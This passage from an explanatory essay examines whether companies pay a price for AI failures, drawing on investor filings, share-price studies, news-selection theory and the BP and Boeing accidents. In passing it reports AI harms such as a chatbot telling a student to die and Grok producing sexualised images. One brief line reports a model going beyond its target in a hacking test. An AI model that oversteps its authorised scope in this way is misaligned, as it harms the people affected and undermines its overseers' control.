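The failures described so far are famous and may therefore be unusual. Larger samples can show whether companies usually face a penalty for harming people who can sue them or stop buying from them, and little penalty for harming anyone else. Nobody has counted penalties across thousands of AI failures, but researchers have measured what companies warn investors about and how share prices move after an incident.

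### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, must regularly describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements, so their filings give some idea of which AI harms they expect to cost them money.

*Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 preprint by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, compares 18,229 of these filings with 9,001 AI incidents since 2016. The incidents come from three public databases, and the filings come from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved.

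An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and gave a quotation to support each label. A human coder labelled 100 of the incidents and agreed closely with the model. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller Claude model also recoded a tenth of the incidents, but two models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so the human check is more reassuring.

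Only 2,230 incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings from before and after the incident. For each of the 1,901, the researchers checked whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next regular filing or a special report.

| | Named the risk type afterwards | Did not name it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
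| Had named it before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Had not named it before | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of harmful chatbot output in its filings. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet didn't mention that kind of harm in any filing before or after.

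Companies named the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% (4 of 169) of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or the concentration of power.

Companies hardly ever wrote about the incident itself. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led to a revision that mentioned the particular technology, product or harm. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the agents had already caused trouble.

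The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad groups instead of 24 types, the share of social harms missing from filings falls from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counts as a warning about damage to public information. The share for system failures stays at 33%, so the gap between the two is much smaller but does not disappear.

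Companies had named 62% of system failures in advance but only 1% of social harms, and chance does not explain the gap. To see how many incidents a company would have named simply because it warned about many things, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year. After shuffling, the figures were 54% for system failures and 29% for social harms.

### Harms that someone can charge to the company

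Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mention a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. Customers who get bad answers can leave, and people whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but few individuals have a claim when disinformation harms a whole country. This fits OpenAI's behaviour in May 2024, when it withdrew a voice after Scarlett Johansson hired lawyers but did nothing visible about the computing power it had promised its safety team.

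Fraud has identifiable victims who lose money, yet companies failed to name the risk in 42% of fraud incidents. In most of them, someone else had misused the AI system, for example to run AI-faked scam advertisements on Facebook, and platforms are seldom liable for what users post. Sympathetic victims were apparently not enough to make companies name the risk when the companies did not have to pay.

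The timing of the warnings fits this explanation less well. Companies began warning about many AI risks at once after ChatGPT's release. Of the 972 times a company first named a type of risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Much of the new text may therefore reflect general alarm about AI more than a calculation about who could sue. But warnings about harm to society did not rise with the others, so the researchers' explanation accounts for the risks companies leave out better than the ones they include.

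Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, found that 4% of American public companies mentioned AI risks in their annual reports for 2020 and 43% did for 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many of the statements were generic. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, reported that 72% of S&P 500 companies called AI a material risk in 2025 and that their greatest worry was reputation. So companies expect audiences to punish them for some AI failures.

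Companies disclose some risks that sound catastrophic. By the autumn of 2026, 45% of the companies had warned in their filings about AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, which only one of them had mentioned by the end of 2022. A company can be the victim of a cyberattack, so it has a selfish reason to warn investors. But if it loosens its own threshold for biological weapons, nearly all of the added danger falls on other people.

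An important limit of the study, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they observed companies' disclosures rather than their costs. If a company issued no warning, the harm may have cost it nothing, or it may not have disclosed the cost. For a company as large as Alphabet, even a costly incident may be too small to interest investors.

In a smaller study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tried to measure whether severity matters. They followed 307 incidents at 21 American companies through a year of filings. Companies described only 4 of them specifically and reported a legal consequence of 3 more. Most of the incidents that appeared in the filings had large financial effects or formal legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its self-driving business, Cruise.

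Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of the 215 limited ones (1.9%). These are too few disclosures to tell whether companies disclose severe incidents more often. The study could have reliably detected a difference only if the rate for severe incidents had reached about 13%.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Share prices come closer to measuring punishment, and the average reaction seems negative. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the failures reduced company value. But such failures usually affect a company's own customers, so the result is weak evidence of how investors react to harm to bystanders.

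The most dramatic estimate comes from Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*. They report an average abnormal loss of 21.04% in the short term, but they studied only five American firms. An average of five can describe none of them. If four firms lost 3% each and the fifth lost 93%, the average would be:

(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 93) ÷ 5 = 21%

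Even without such an extreme case, the uncertainty is large. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure). The standard error is then 20 ÷ √5, or about 9 points. With only five firms, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from a loss of 46% to a gain of 4%.

The firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without AI incidents, so investors may have been selling shares in companies already in trouble. The spillover to the rest of the financial industry was very small, a loss of 0.13% over three days.

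Cyber incidents provide a more plausible benchmark. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, which uses data from 2012 to 2022, finds no statistically significant average loss across all incidents and an average loss of 1.3% for data breaches. The 21% figure is sixteen times the average for data breaches, and a sample of five firms is far too small to show that AI incidents normally cause losses that large.

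Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues found in 2026 that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Perhaps investors had already allowed for it. But eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, account for 87% of the incidents with a disclosed risk type in the November study. If the companies that warn investors are mostly very large, a single incident might barely affect their share prices even without a warning.

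Investors can also react before any harm occurs. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares the stock returns of American companies outside the technology industry around ChatGPT's release, using ESG scores, which rate a company's environmental, social and governance record. The worst-scoring fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9% over about two weeks, while the best-scoring fifth gained about 1%. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most. Low-scoring companies underperformed again when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman.

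The researchers conclude that investors were allowing for rare, expensive AI failures. If so, a share price can fall before anyone is hurt. But the risk is mainly that the company itself will face lawsuits, fines or data breaches, so investors are still reacting to costs they would bear.

A hypothetical story can have the same effect when it threatens investors' profits. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reported in February that a viral 7,000-word memo had sent markets tumbling by describing a future in which companies replace workers with AI tools that soon become cheap commodities. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause that same month.

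Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-driven Risk with Stock Prices*, identified days when the shares of major AI companies were unusually volatile together, then looked for the causes. She found acquisitions, new products, new versions and regulation, but no safety failures. However, her method is designed to detect shocks to the whole industry and could easily miss a failure at one company.

None of these studies estimates how a broken safety promise affects a company's share price. Many of the best-known cases involved private companies, whose shares aren't publicly traded, and a sample of incidents would rarely include such cases anyway.

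### What incident databases leave out

All three databases in the November study depend on news coverage. The largest belongs to the OECD, whose monitor automatically groups news reports about AI. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so a rising incident count may partly reflect how much journalists write about AI.

The databases therefore cannot show which failures the press ignored. They can even hide the effect of publicity. Suppose there are 1,000 visible product harms and 1,000 broken promises, and reporters cover half of the harms but only 2% of the broken promises. Suppose also that audiences punish a tenth of the failures that are covered and none of the others.

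| | All cases | In the database | Punished | Share of database punished | Share of all cases punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harms | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 5% |
| Broken promises | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.2% |

In this invented example, audiences punish visible product harms 25 times as often as broken safety promises, but a researcher with only the database would conclude that they treat the two alike.

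For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit response in 6,893 of them, or 71%. The responses included restrictions on a product, legal action and plain denial. But a lawsuit or a withdrawn product is often the reason a reporter writes the story, so the proportion of all AI failures that draw a response is probably much lower.

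The definition of an incident also excludes many broken commitments. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. For example, the OECD classed a report that hackers might attack brain implants as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the monitor's reports of actual harm. A developer's decision to loosen a threshold, however dangerous, would at most have counted as a hazard, so their sample would have excluded it.

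The sample is also distorted because some incidents cannot be traced to a company. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those the researchers could match to filings. In nearly half of the misuse cases, the records list no company that provided or used the AI system. Audiences likewise cannot punish a developer nobody has identified.

The study also leaves out the companies that matter most to this comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither had annual filings to compare. OpenAI was involved in more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranks high. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, after the study's data ended, so researchers should be able to include it in future.

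### What people say they fear

Surveys avoid press selection because researchers question people directly, and can ask about disasters that have not happened. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 118 AI researchers to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, ranging from bias and loss of privacy to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation.

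Voters and researchers both thought existential disasters, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but would be much more damaging if they happened. Voters rated the dangers as more likely and worse than the researchers did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down. The researchers' answers deserve less weight because the team invited about 8,000 of them, and those who replied may have had unusual views.

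The survey predates most of the lawsuits and break-ins described earlier, so opinion may have shifted. Morning Consult's 2026 poll on military AI in the United States and JWS Research's 2026 poll on Australians' general view of AI covered narrower questions but also found plenty of unease.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after it dropped its pledge. If people feared catastrophe and acted on that fear, the company should have lost customers. The growth does not prove that people were lying to pollsters, because answering a survey is very different from leaving a company.

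Survey respondents have the danger described to them, while in ordinary life people have to hear about a changed safety policy and connect it with that danger themselves. Respondents also give up nothing by answering, whereas people who leave a chatbot because of catastrophic risk lose a useful product and make almost no difference to the risk. Those who leave because it gives bad answers get a better product in return.

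Many worried people may not think punishing companies is their job. More than half of the voters in the 2024 survey wanted treaties, international organisations or charities to manage the risks of advanced AI, while about 26% chose technology companies. Someone with those views could keep an AI subscription and vote for stricter laws without being inconsistent. Worried people may also see no safer developer to switch to.

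The ratings also don't show that people consider catastrophe the most serious problem overall. Rating scales are too crude for multiplying likelihood by impact. On seven-point scales, a voter might give privacy failures 6 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and the collapse of civilisation 2 and 7. Multiplying the scores puts privacy ahead, 18 to 14. But if the same voter thinks there is a 1% chance of a collapse that kills a billion people, the expected toll is 10 million deaths. Researchers would have to ask for probabilities and numbers of victims to tell whether audiences react to catastrophic risk less than their own beliefs imply they should.

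## How newsrooms and public attention select among failures

Most people learn of an AI failure only if an editor chooses to cover it or someone they follow shares it, and both pass over far more than they choose. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to explain these choices, how coverage affects people's worries, and why interest fades.

### What makes an event news

Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, compared a newspaper to someone turning the dial of a radio with a huge number of stations. The listener can't hear them all, so they stop at signals that are strong, clear, familiar or surprising. Galtung and Ruge derived twelve factors from this comparison that make an event more likely to become news. Eight come from the psychology of perception. They thought the other four mattered mostly in the West, where editors prefer events that have bad outcomes, involve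 powerful nations or powerful people, or seem to result from the actions of particular people.

One factor, which they called frequency, is the time an event takes to unfold and make sense. A murder happens between one day's paper and the next, so a reporter can tell the whole story. Slow developments go unreported until they reach a climax, which is why newspapers ignore the building of a dam and cover its opening. Google's missing safety report was an extreme case because nothing visibly changed from one day to the next. Campaigners later gave reporters an event to cover by staging a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's office.

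OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 drew little notice, and its ambiguity explains this better than its timing does. Galtung and Ruge expected editors to prefer events with one obvious meaning, and a revised framework can look like a retreat or a sensible update. Their frequency factor, which favors events that fit the news cycle, cannot explain the lack of notice, since OpenAI published the framework on a particular day.

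They also expected journalists to exaggerate whatever had made an event newsworthy, and expected further exaggeration at every step from reporter to reader. Some news reports similarly turned Anthropic's conditional pledge to pause into an absolute promise.

Galtung and Ruge tested some of these ideas on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They predicted that coverage of culturally distant countries would concentrate on leaders. In news of the Congo crisis, top Congolese leaders appeared in 47% of items and ordinary Congolese in 30%. For Belgians, who were more familiar to Norwegian readers, the figures were 15% and 35%. The test covered only published items, so it could not show what the newspapers had left out. *50 years of Galtung and Ruge* (Joye, Heinrich and Wöhlert, 2016) reports that later tests have often reached conflicting conclusions.

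Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, tested the twelve factors on three British dailies and proposed ten "news values" of their own. In *What is news?* (2016), they looked for those ten values in 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. They found bad news in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49% and entertainment in 47%. Magnitude, which covers the number of people involved and the potential impact, is the closest of the ten to seriousness, and it appeared in only 23%.

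The news stories that readers shared were even lighter, and the most popular on Facebook was a set of pictures of icicles. Of 25 stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter that year, 17 were entertaining, 16 were surprising, 14 were bad news, and only 3 concerned powerful people or institutions.

These percentages do not measure how much each quality helps a story. If half of the stories editors rejected were also surprising, surprise gave a story no advantage.

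### Scoring Google's two failures

Galtung and Ruge suggested the simplest way to use such a list, which is to give an event a point for each factor it meets and add them up. Harcup and O'Neill's 2016 list has fifteen news values, including new ones for striking pictures and for stories people are likely to share. The table shows scores on this list for Gemini's false pictures of February 2024 and the missing safety report of spring 2025, with half a point where it is arguable whether a value applies.

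| News value | False pictures | Missing report |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | ½ (Fox ran its own tests) | 1 (a few reporters pursued it) |
| Bad news | 1 (offence and an apology) | ½ (a possible breach, no known harm) |
| Conflict | 1 (a row about race) | ½ (specialists against Google) |
| Surprise | 1 (an Asian Nazi soldier) | 0 (few readers expected a report) |
| Audio-visuals | 1 | 0 |
| Shareability | 1 (fits in a screenshot) | 0 |
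| Entertainment | 1 (easy to joke about) | 0 |
| Drama | ½ (Google switched the feature off) | 0 (nothing changed from day to day) |
| Follow-up | 1 (Google's AI troubles were already news) | 1 (so was its new model) |
| Power elite | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude | ½ (many users, slight harm) | ½ (grave risk, unknown probability) |
| Celebrity | 0 | 0 |
| Good news | 0 | 0 |
| News organisation's agenda | ½ (suited critics of liberal bias) | ½ (suited an AI policy newsletter) |
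| **Total** | **11** | **6** |

The pictures score well ahead of the report, and they still lead 9 to 8 if every arguable mark goes against them. But surprise, audio-visuals, shareability and entertainment all count much the same thing, a funny picture. Treating those four as one value cuts the pictures' lead to 8 to 6, and if the report also gets every arguable mark, it leads 8 to 6. The pictures' advantage therefore depends heavily on how much editors value a funny picture, and the list gives no weights.

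Neither failure had a victim a newspaper could name, so an identifiable victim cannot explain the difference in coverage. The list also has no entry for identifiable victims. Adam Raine's death and a company's poor results would both count as bad news, although a named boy and his parents surely made a great difference to how people responded.

### What the list could have predicted

Anyone who scores the pictures today already knows that people shared them, so giving them a point for shareability is partly circular. Lists of news values are also permissive. Galtung and Ruge imagined that an event might need six of their twelve factors to become news, and pointed out that it could score exactly six in 924 ways. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of the twelve factors, 2,510 (61%) contain six or more, so a researcher can nearly always find a reason why a published story became news.

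Some of the factors predict opposite outcomes. Galtung and Ruge thought that a subject already in the headlines would stay there, but also that editors want variety and so set a higher threshold for another story of the same kind. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, in the same week that Grok praised Hitler. Mostly specialists paid attention to the missing card, which editors' desire for variety would explain. But if it had become a big story, the tendency of subjects to stay in the headlines would have explained that equally well.

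In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill describe their list of news values as a tool for further research and admit that luck, deadlines and the type of newspaper also affect which stories are chosen. In *The Value of News Values*, Harcup later suggested that such "values" are really lists of the components of news stories. These lists are useful, but they don't yet explain why editors choose one story over another.

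A fair test would have people score each failure on the day it happened, before anyone knew how much coverage it would get. On the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a scorer could easily have predicted that a missing document would attract little interest, since it offered no picture or joke. In May 2024, the same scorer would have expected Scarlett Johansson's complaint to get more coverage than the report that OpenAI had denied its safety team computing power, because the complaint involved a celebrity and a recording anyone could play.

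Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 would have been harder to score. It had no pictures, but it involved a powerful company, a conflict and some surprise, because Anthropic was known for caution. The list sets no threshold for coverage, so a scorer could not have known whether that was enough. The rewrite got wide coverage, but there is no sign that it did Anthropic much harm. Even a perfect theory of news selection would explain only who gets attention, and attention is just one part of what determines who gets punished.

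### From coverage to concern

News coverage may affect which problems people think about more than it affects their opinions of them. Researchers call this agenda-setting. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked each voter to name the main issues, regardless of what politicians were saying, then measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes had given to the same issues.

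The correlation between the voters' priorities and the amount of coverage was 0.967 for prominent items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are less impressive than they look because they compare group averages across only a few broad issues, such as foreign policy and civil rights, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Later comparisons have mostly found correlations of 0.5 or more.

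McCombs and Shaw said that their correlations did not prove that the press had set voters' priorities. Journalists might have been following the public, although that is unlikely because five of the nine news sources were national and the other four came from outside Chapel Hill. A more plausible explanation is that real events, such as the Vietnam War, concerned both voters and journalists.

McCombs and Shaw didn't give the voters they surveyed a list of issues, so the answers reflected what was already on voters' minds. Surveys that describe an AI catastrophe can't measure this, and someone who fears one when asked may rarely think about it otherwise.

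Coverage can also discuss a subject at length but leave out its substance. In 1968, analysis of the presidential race, such as whether a candidate could win, made up 25% of the major items about Richard Nixon and 35% of those about George Wallace. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, reporters likewise soon turned to whether he would get his job back.

### How a scare spreads

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this tendency can reinforce itself. When people repeat a fear they have heard, the danger becomes easier to recall and so more believable, which leads still more people to voice the fear.

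Some people may join in because they believe the others know something. Others may want approval or be afraid to disagree in public. Both motives can operate at once.

The first can mislead perfectly sensible people. Suppose that a chatbot is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. They speak in turn, and the first two both say "dangerous" because their hints point that way. The third has a hint that it is safe. If she weighs all three hints equally, the odds that it is dangerous are:

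(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 2.33 to 1, or 70%

So she says "dangerous" too, against her own hint. Her statement added no information, so everyone after her faces the same calculation, and a hundred people can end up agreeing based on only two hints. If the chatbot is safe, both of those hints will be wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Kuran and Sunstein worry most about public alarm over small risks, though they accept that campaigns can also draw attention to neglected ones. They add that a cascade of alarm can stay within a small group. This may have happened when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, and the complaint spread among people who already followed AI safety but reached few others. A cascade usually needs a striking event to start it, and a change to a footnote is not very striking.

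### Dread without an event

Research on how people judge hazards makes the quiet reaction to loosened thresholds harder to understand. Death rates explain only part of these judgements, according to Paul Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987). People are also more afraid of hazards that fill them with dread, could kill many people at once or threaten future generations, and of those that are new and poorly understood. A virus designed with help from AI fits this description closely. If fear of the outcome were enough, a company that weakened its safeguards against biological weapons would face an uproar.

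Some safety failures may attract little attention because they aren't tied to an event. OpenAI's early report of a model going beyond its target in a hacking test alarmed few people, while the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed many, although the two also differed greatly in scale.

The public can become alarmed without an accident. In the 1970s, biologists' caution about recombinant DNA, a method of combining genes from different organisms, set off wide public alarm although the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists had publicly called for a halt to some of their own experiments, an event that was easy to understand. By contrast, an AI developer that loosens a safety threshold usually presents the change as routine, and its model stays on sale.

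Another explanation is that people have difficulty with probabilities. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe an experiment on arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers vividly described the cancer that arsenic causes, people were willing to pay about the same to remove the risk even when it was ten times as large. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one.

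Sunstein and Zeckhauser take this as evidence that fear makes people overreact to unlikely disasters. It could also make them underreact to a broken promise. If dropping a safeguard raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is ten times as great, but someone who already feared the catastrophe may be no more afraid than before. The developer has changed the probability, which people in these experiments ignored. We can only guess whether they would also ignore it in a company's safety policy, since the policy probably wouldn't state it.

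### How interest fades

Downs (1972) thought that public interest in most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular "issue-attention cycle", whether or not the problems themselves change much. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces his account of the cycle's five stages. The case of Grok making pictures of undressed women and children fits some of these stages well.

| Downs's stage | The Grok pictures |
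|---|---|
| Before the problem is public: some experts are alarmed, but few others notice | By May 2025, a report that Grok would remove women's clothes in photographs |
| Alarmed discovery: people are shocked, and confident of a quick solution | From 31 December 2025 to mid-January 2026, as pictures flood X and regulators respond within days |
| Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would require sacrifices, often from them | Hardly visible |
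| Decline: people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over | From mid-January 2026, after X announces restrictions |
| After the peak: occasional revivals of interest, while new laws and institutions remain | The rest of 2026, with continuing investigations, a European ban and lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon |

The third stage of Downs's cycle is missing from the Grok case because a solution would have required no sacrifice from most people. Downs was thinking of problems such as smog, where drivers learn that cleaner air might mean less driving. Grok's rivals had already built products that refused such requests. People more likely lost interest because X said it had fixed the problem. Downs was also describing broad social problems, so his scheme may not fit a single company's scandal well.

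His third stage suits catastrophic risk better. Slower or more cautious AI development would deprive people of tools they use every day.

Official activity can continue after public interest fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. In the five areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. The general growth of government could account for some of that. But the Grok case has followed the same pattern so far, since the two state lawsuits and the European ban all came ten months or more after the worst of the flood.

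How long a story lasts seems to depend on whether new events keep following. OpenAI faded from television within months of Altman's firing, while lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have kept that subject in the news for two years. A missing safety report doesn't lead to a steady series of new events, and the company can usually end the story for everyone except specialists by publishing something, even if it has little detail.

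## Why stock markets punish industrial accidents but not the neglect before them

Investors have more reason than newspaper readers to study a dull safety report, because they lose money if the company has a disaster. The history of AI companies is too short to show whether they do. Oil, chemical and aircraft companies have decades of accidents and daily share prices, so researchers can compare how investors reacted to the danger before an accident with how they reacted to the accident itself.

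### BP from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 others. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid shot out of a vent, and the engine of a parked truck ignited the vapour.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) traced the explosion to years of cost-cutting. BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries after merging with Amoco in 1999, and executives asked for another 25% in 2004. Cost also discouraged managers from replacing the vent with a flare, which would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. BP had plenty of warning. In 2002 the refinery's new manager found its equipment "in complete decline", and its 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months".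 BP disagreed with parts of the board's report but did not elaborate, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007).

Investors had not seen those documents, but they got a public warning on 16 January 2007, when a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reported on all five of BP's American refineries. BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries, such as slips and car accidents, as proof that it was also preventing fires and explosions, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*. An investor who checked the same injury figures would have made the same mistake. John Browne, the chief executive, responded by promising that BP would become "an industry leader in process safety management", according to BP's *Statement on Safety Report*.

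On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven workers died, and the well caused the largest marine oil spill in American history.

| News about BP | Change in the share price |
|---|---|
| March 2004: an explosion in the United States, with no deaths or serious injuries | −0.3% abnormal return over two days |
| March 2005: the Texas City explosion | −2.2% abnormal return over two days, +1.0% after 120 trading days |
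| January 2007: the Baker report | −1.5% on the day, before removing the market's movement |
| April 2010: Deepwater Horizon, first week | About −6% abnormal return |
| 19 April to 25 June 2010 | −55%, before removing the market's movement |

The figures for 2004 and 2005 come from *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010), and the 55% fall comes from *BP lost 55% shareholder value after the Deepwater Horizon incident* (Market Realist, 2014). Even the small fall in 2007 probably overstates the reaction to the Baker report, because weak oil prices were pushing down the whole sector that day (MarketWatch, 2007).

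Investors may have been losing faith in BP more gradually. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that BP's shares had fallen 17% in the year before the Baker report, while Exxon Mobil's had risen 18%. But BP had also lost production because it shut part of an Alaskan oil field after a spill and delayed a large new platform.

The Baker panel studied refineries, so its readers could hardly have predicted a blowout at an offshore well. Two months later, the Chemical Safety Board gave a broader warning when it disclosed that BP's own auditors had examined 35 of the company's businesses worldwide in 2004 and found widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules. That information had been public for three years when the rig exploded.

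Even after the explosion, investors seem to have reacted more to the likely cost than to the damage itself. Writing two weeks into the spill, Laguna and Capelle-Blancard (2010) found in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* that the steepest share-price fall came after 28 April. By then BP had failed to stop the leak, and President Obama had said the company was "ultimately responsible" for the cost of the clean-up.

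It is hard to tell how much of BP's loss was a reputational penalty. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard put the loss by 30 April at $25 billion, or 12%, which implies that BP had been worth about $208 billion. A 55% fall would then be about $114 billion, and BP has paid more than $60 billion in settlements and fines. The remaining $50 billion or so includes the fall in the wider market as well as any lost reputation. Investors in June 2010 also had to guess the eventual bill, and the share price later recovered part of the loss.

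McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, measured BP's reputation using surveys that score brands from −100 to +100. They compared BP's score with a weighted average of 15 other brands, mostly Shell, that had tracked it closely before the Deepwater Horizon accident. BP's score fell more than 50 points below that average. It recovered about half of that gap within 18 months but was still about 15 points behind at the end of 2017.

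McGuire and his colleagues found no statistically significant loss in BP's stock returns from one to seven years after the spill. This suggests that the public's lasting dislike of BP did no further damage to its shares, perhaps because motorists can think badly of an oil company and still buy its fuel. The finding doesn't show that shareholders recovered their earlier losses, because a share that halves and then rises at the ordinary rate has normal returns after the fall.

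### Boeing's two crashes

Boeing sells aircraft to airlines, so the people who die in a crash are mostly the airlines' passengers, not Boeing's customers. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing's shares fell nearly 7% that day, in a weak market, but by the beginning of March 2019 they had reached a record high.

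On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. Boeing's shares fell about 5% the next day and 6% the day after, as one country after another grounded the plane.

The danger to passengers was therefore greatest while the shares were rising. In December 2018 the American aviation regulator estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Investors could not account for this estimate because it became public only a year later. They knew that an almost new aircraft had crashed, but could still blame the airline or its pilots.

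After the second crash, regulators grounded the plane in the United States for 20 months, and airlines cancelled orders and demanded compensation. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge with the Justice Department for $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for relatives of the dead. Many families also won money through their own lawsuits. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but Boeing's shares fell about 8% on the next trading day, more than after the Lion Air crash. Deaths alone cannot explain these reactions, and investors seem to have been considering how many aircraft Boeing would be able to sell.

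Boeing's customers had limited ways to punish it. Airbus, the only other large maker of comparable planes, already had years of orders to fill, so an airline that switched would have had to wait.

### The fine, and what investors add to it

Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, particularly because share prices are noisy. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005, for which 38 listed companies were responsible. The companies' shares had an average abnormal return of −1.3% over two days. Returns were negative after about three-quarters of the accidents, but only ten of the losses were individually statistically significant.

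Once an accident had happened, companies lost more if the harm was more serious. Each death or serious injury was associated with an extra loss of $164 million, and a release of toxic chemicals with an extra $1 billion, although the plausible range for a release is $190 million to $1.82 billion. Companies with more past accidents also lost more. The researchers suggest that investors attribute an accident to bad luck when a company has a good record, much as a customer might excuse a trusted AI developer for dropping a pledge.

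These losses include wrecked equipment, lost production and compensation, as well as damage to reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) isolated the reputational penalty for companies that had broken environmental laws. In its sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation, according to a document of the same title from the asset manager Mirova.

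That fall was about the same size as the legal penalties, so almost none of it can be attributed to lost reputation. Most of the legal cost was for compliance and clean-up. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, citing the same research, give an average of $93.2 million for these and $13.2 million for fines and damages. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent cases, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational penalty.

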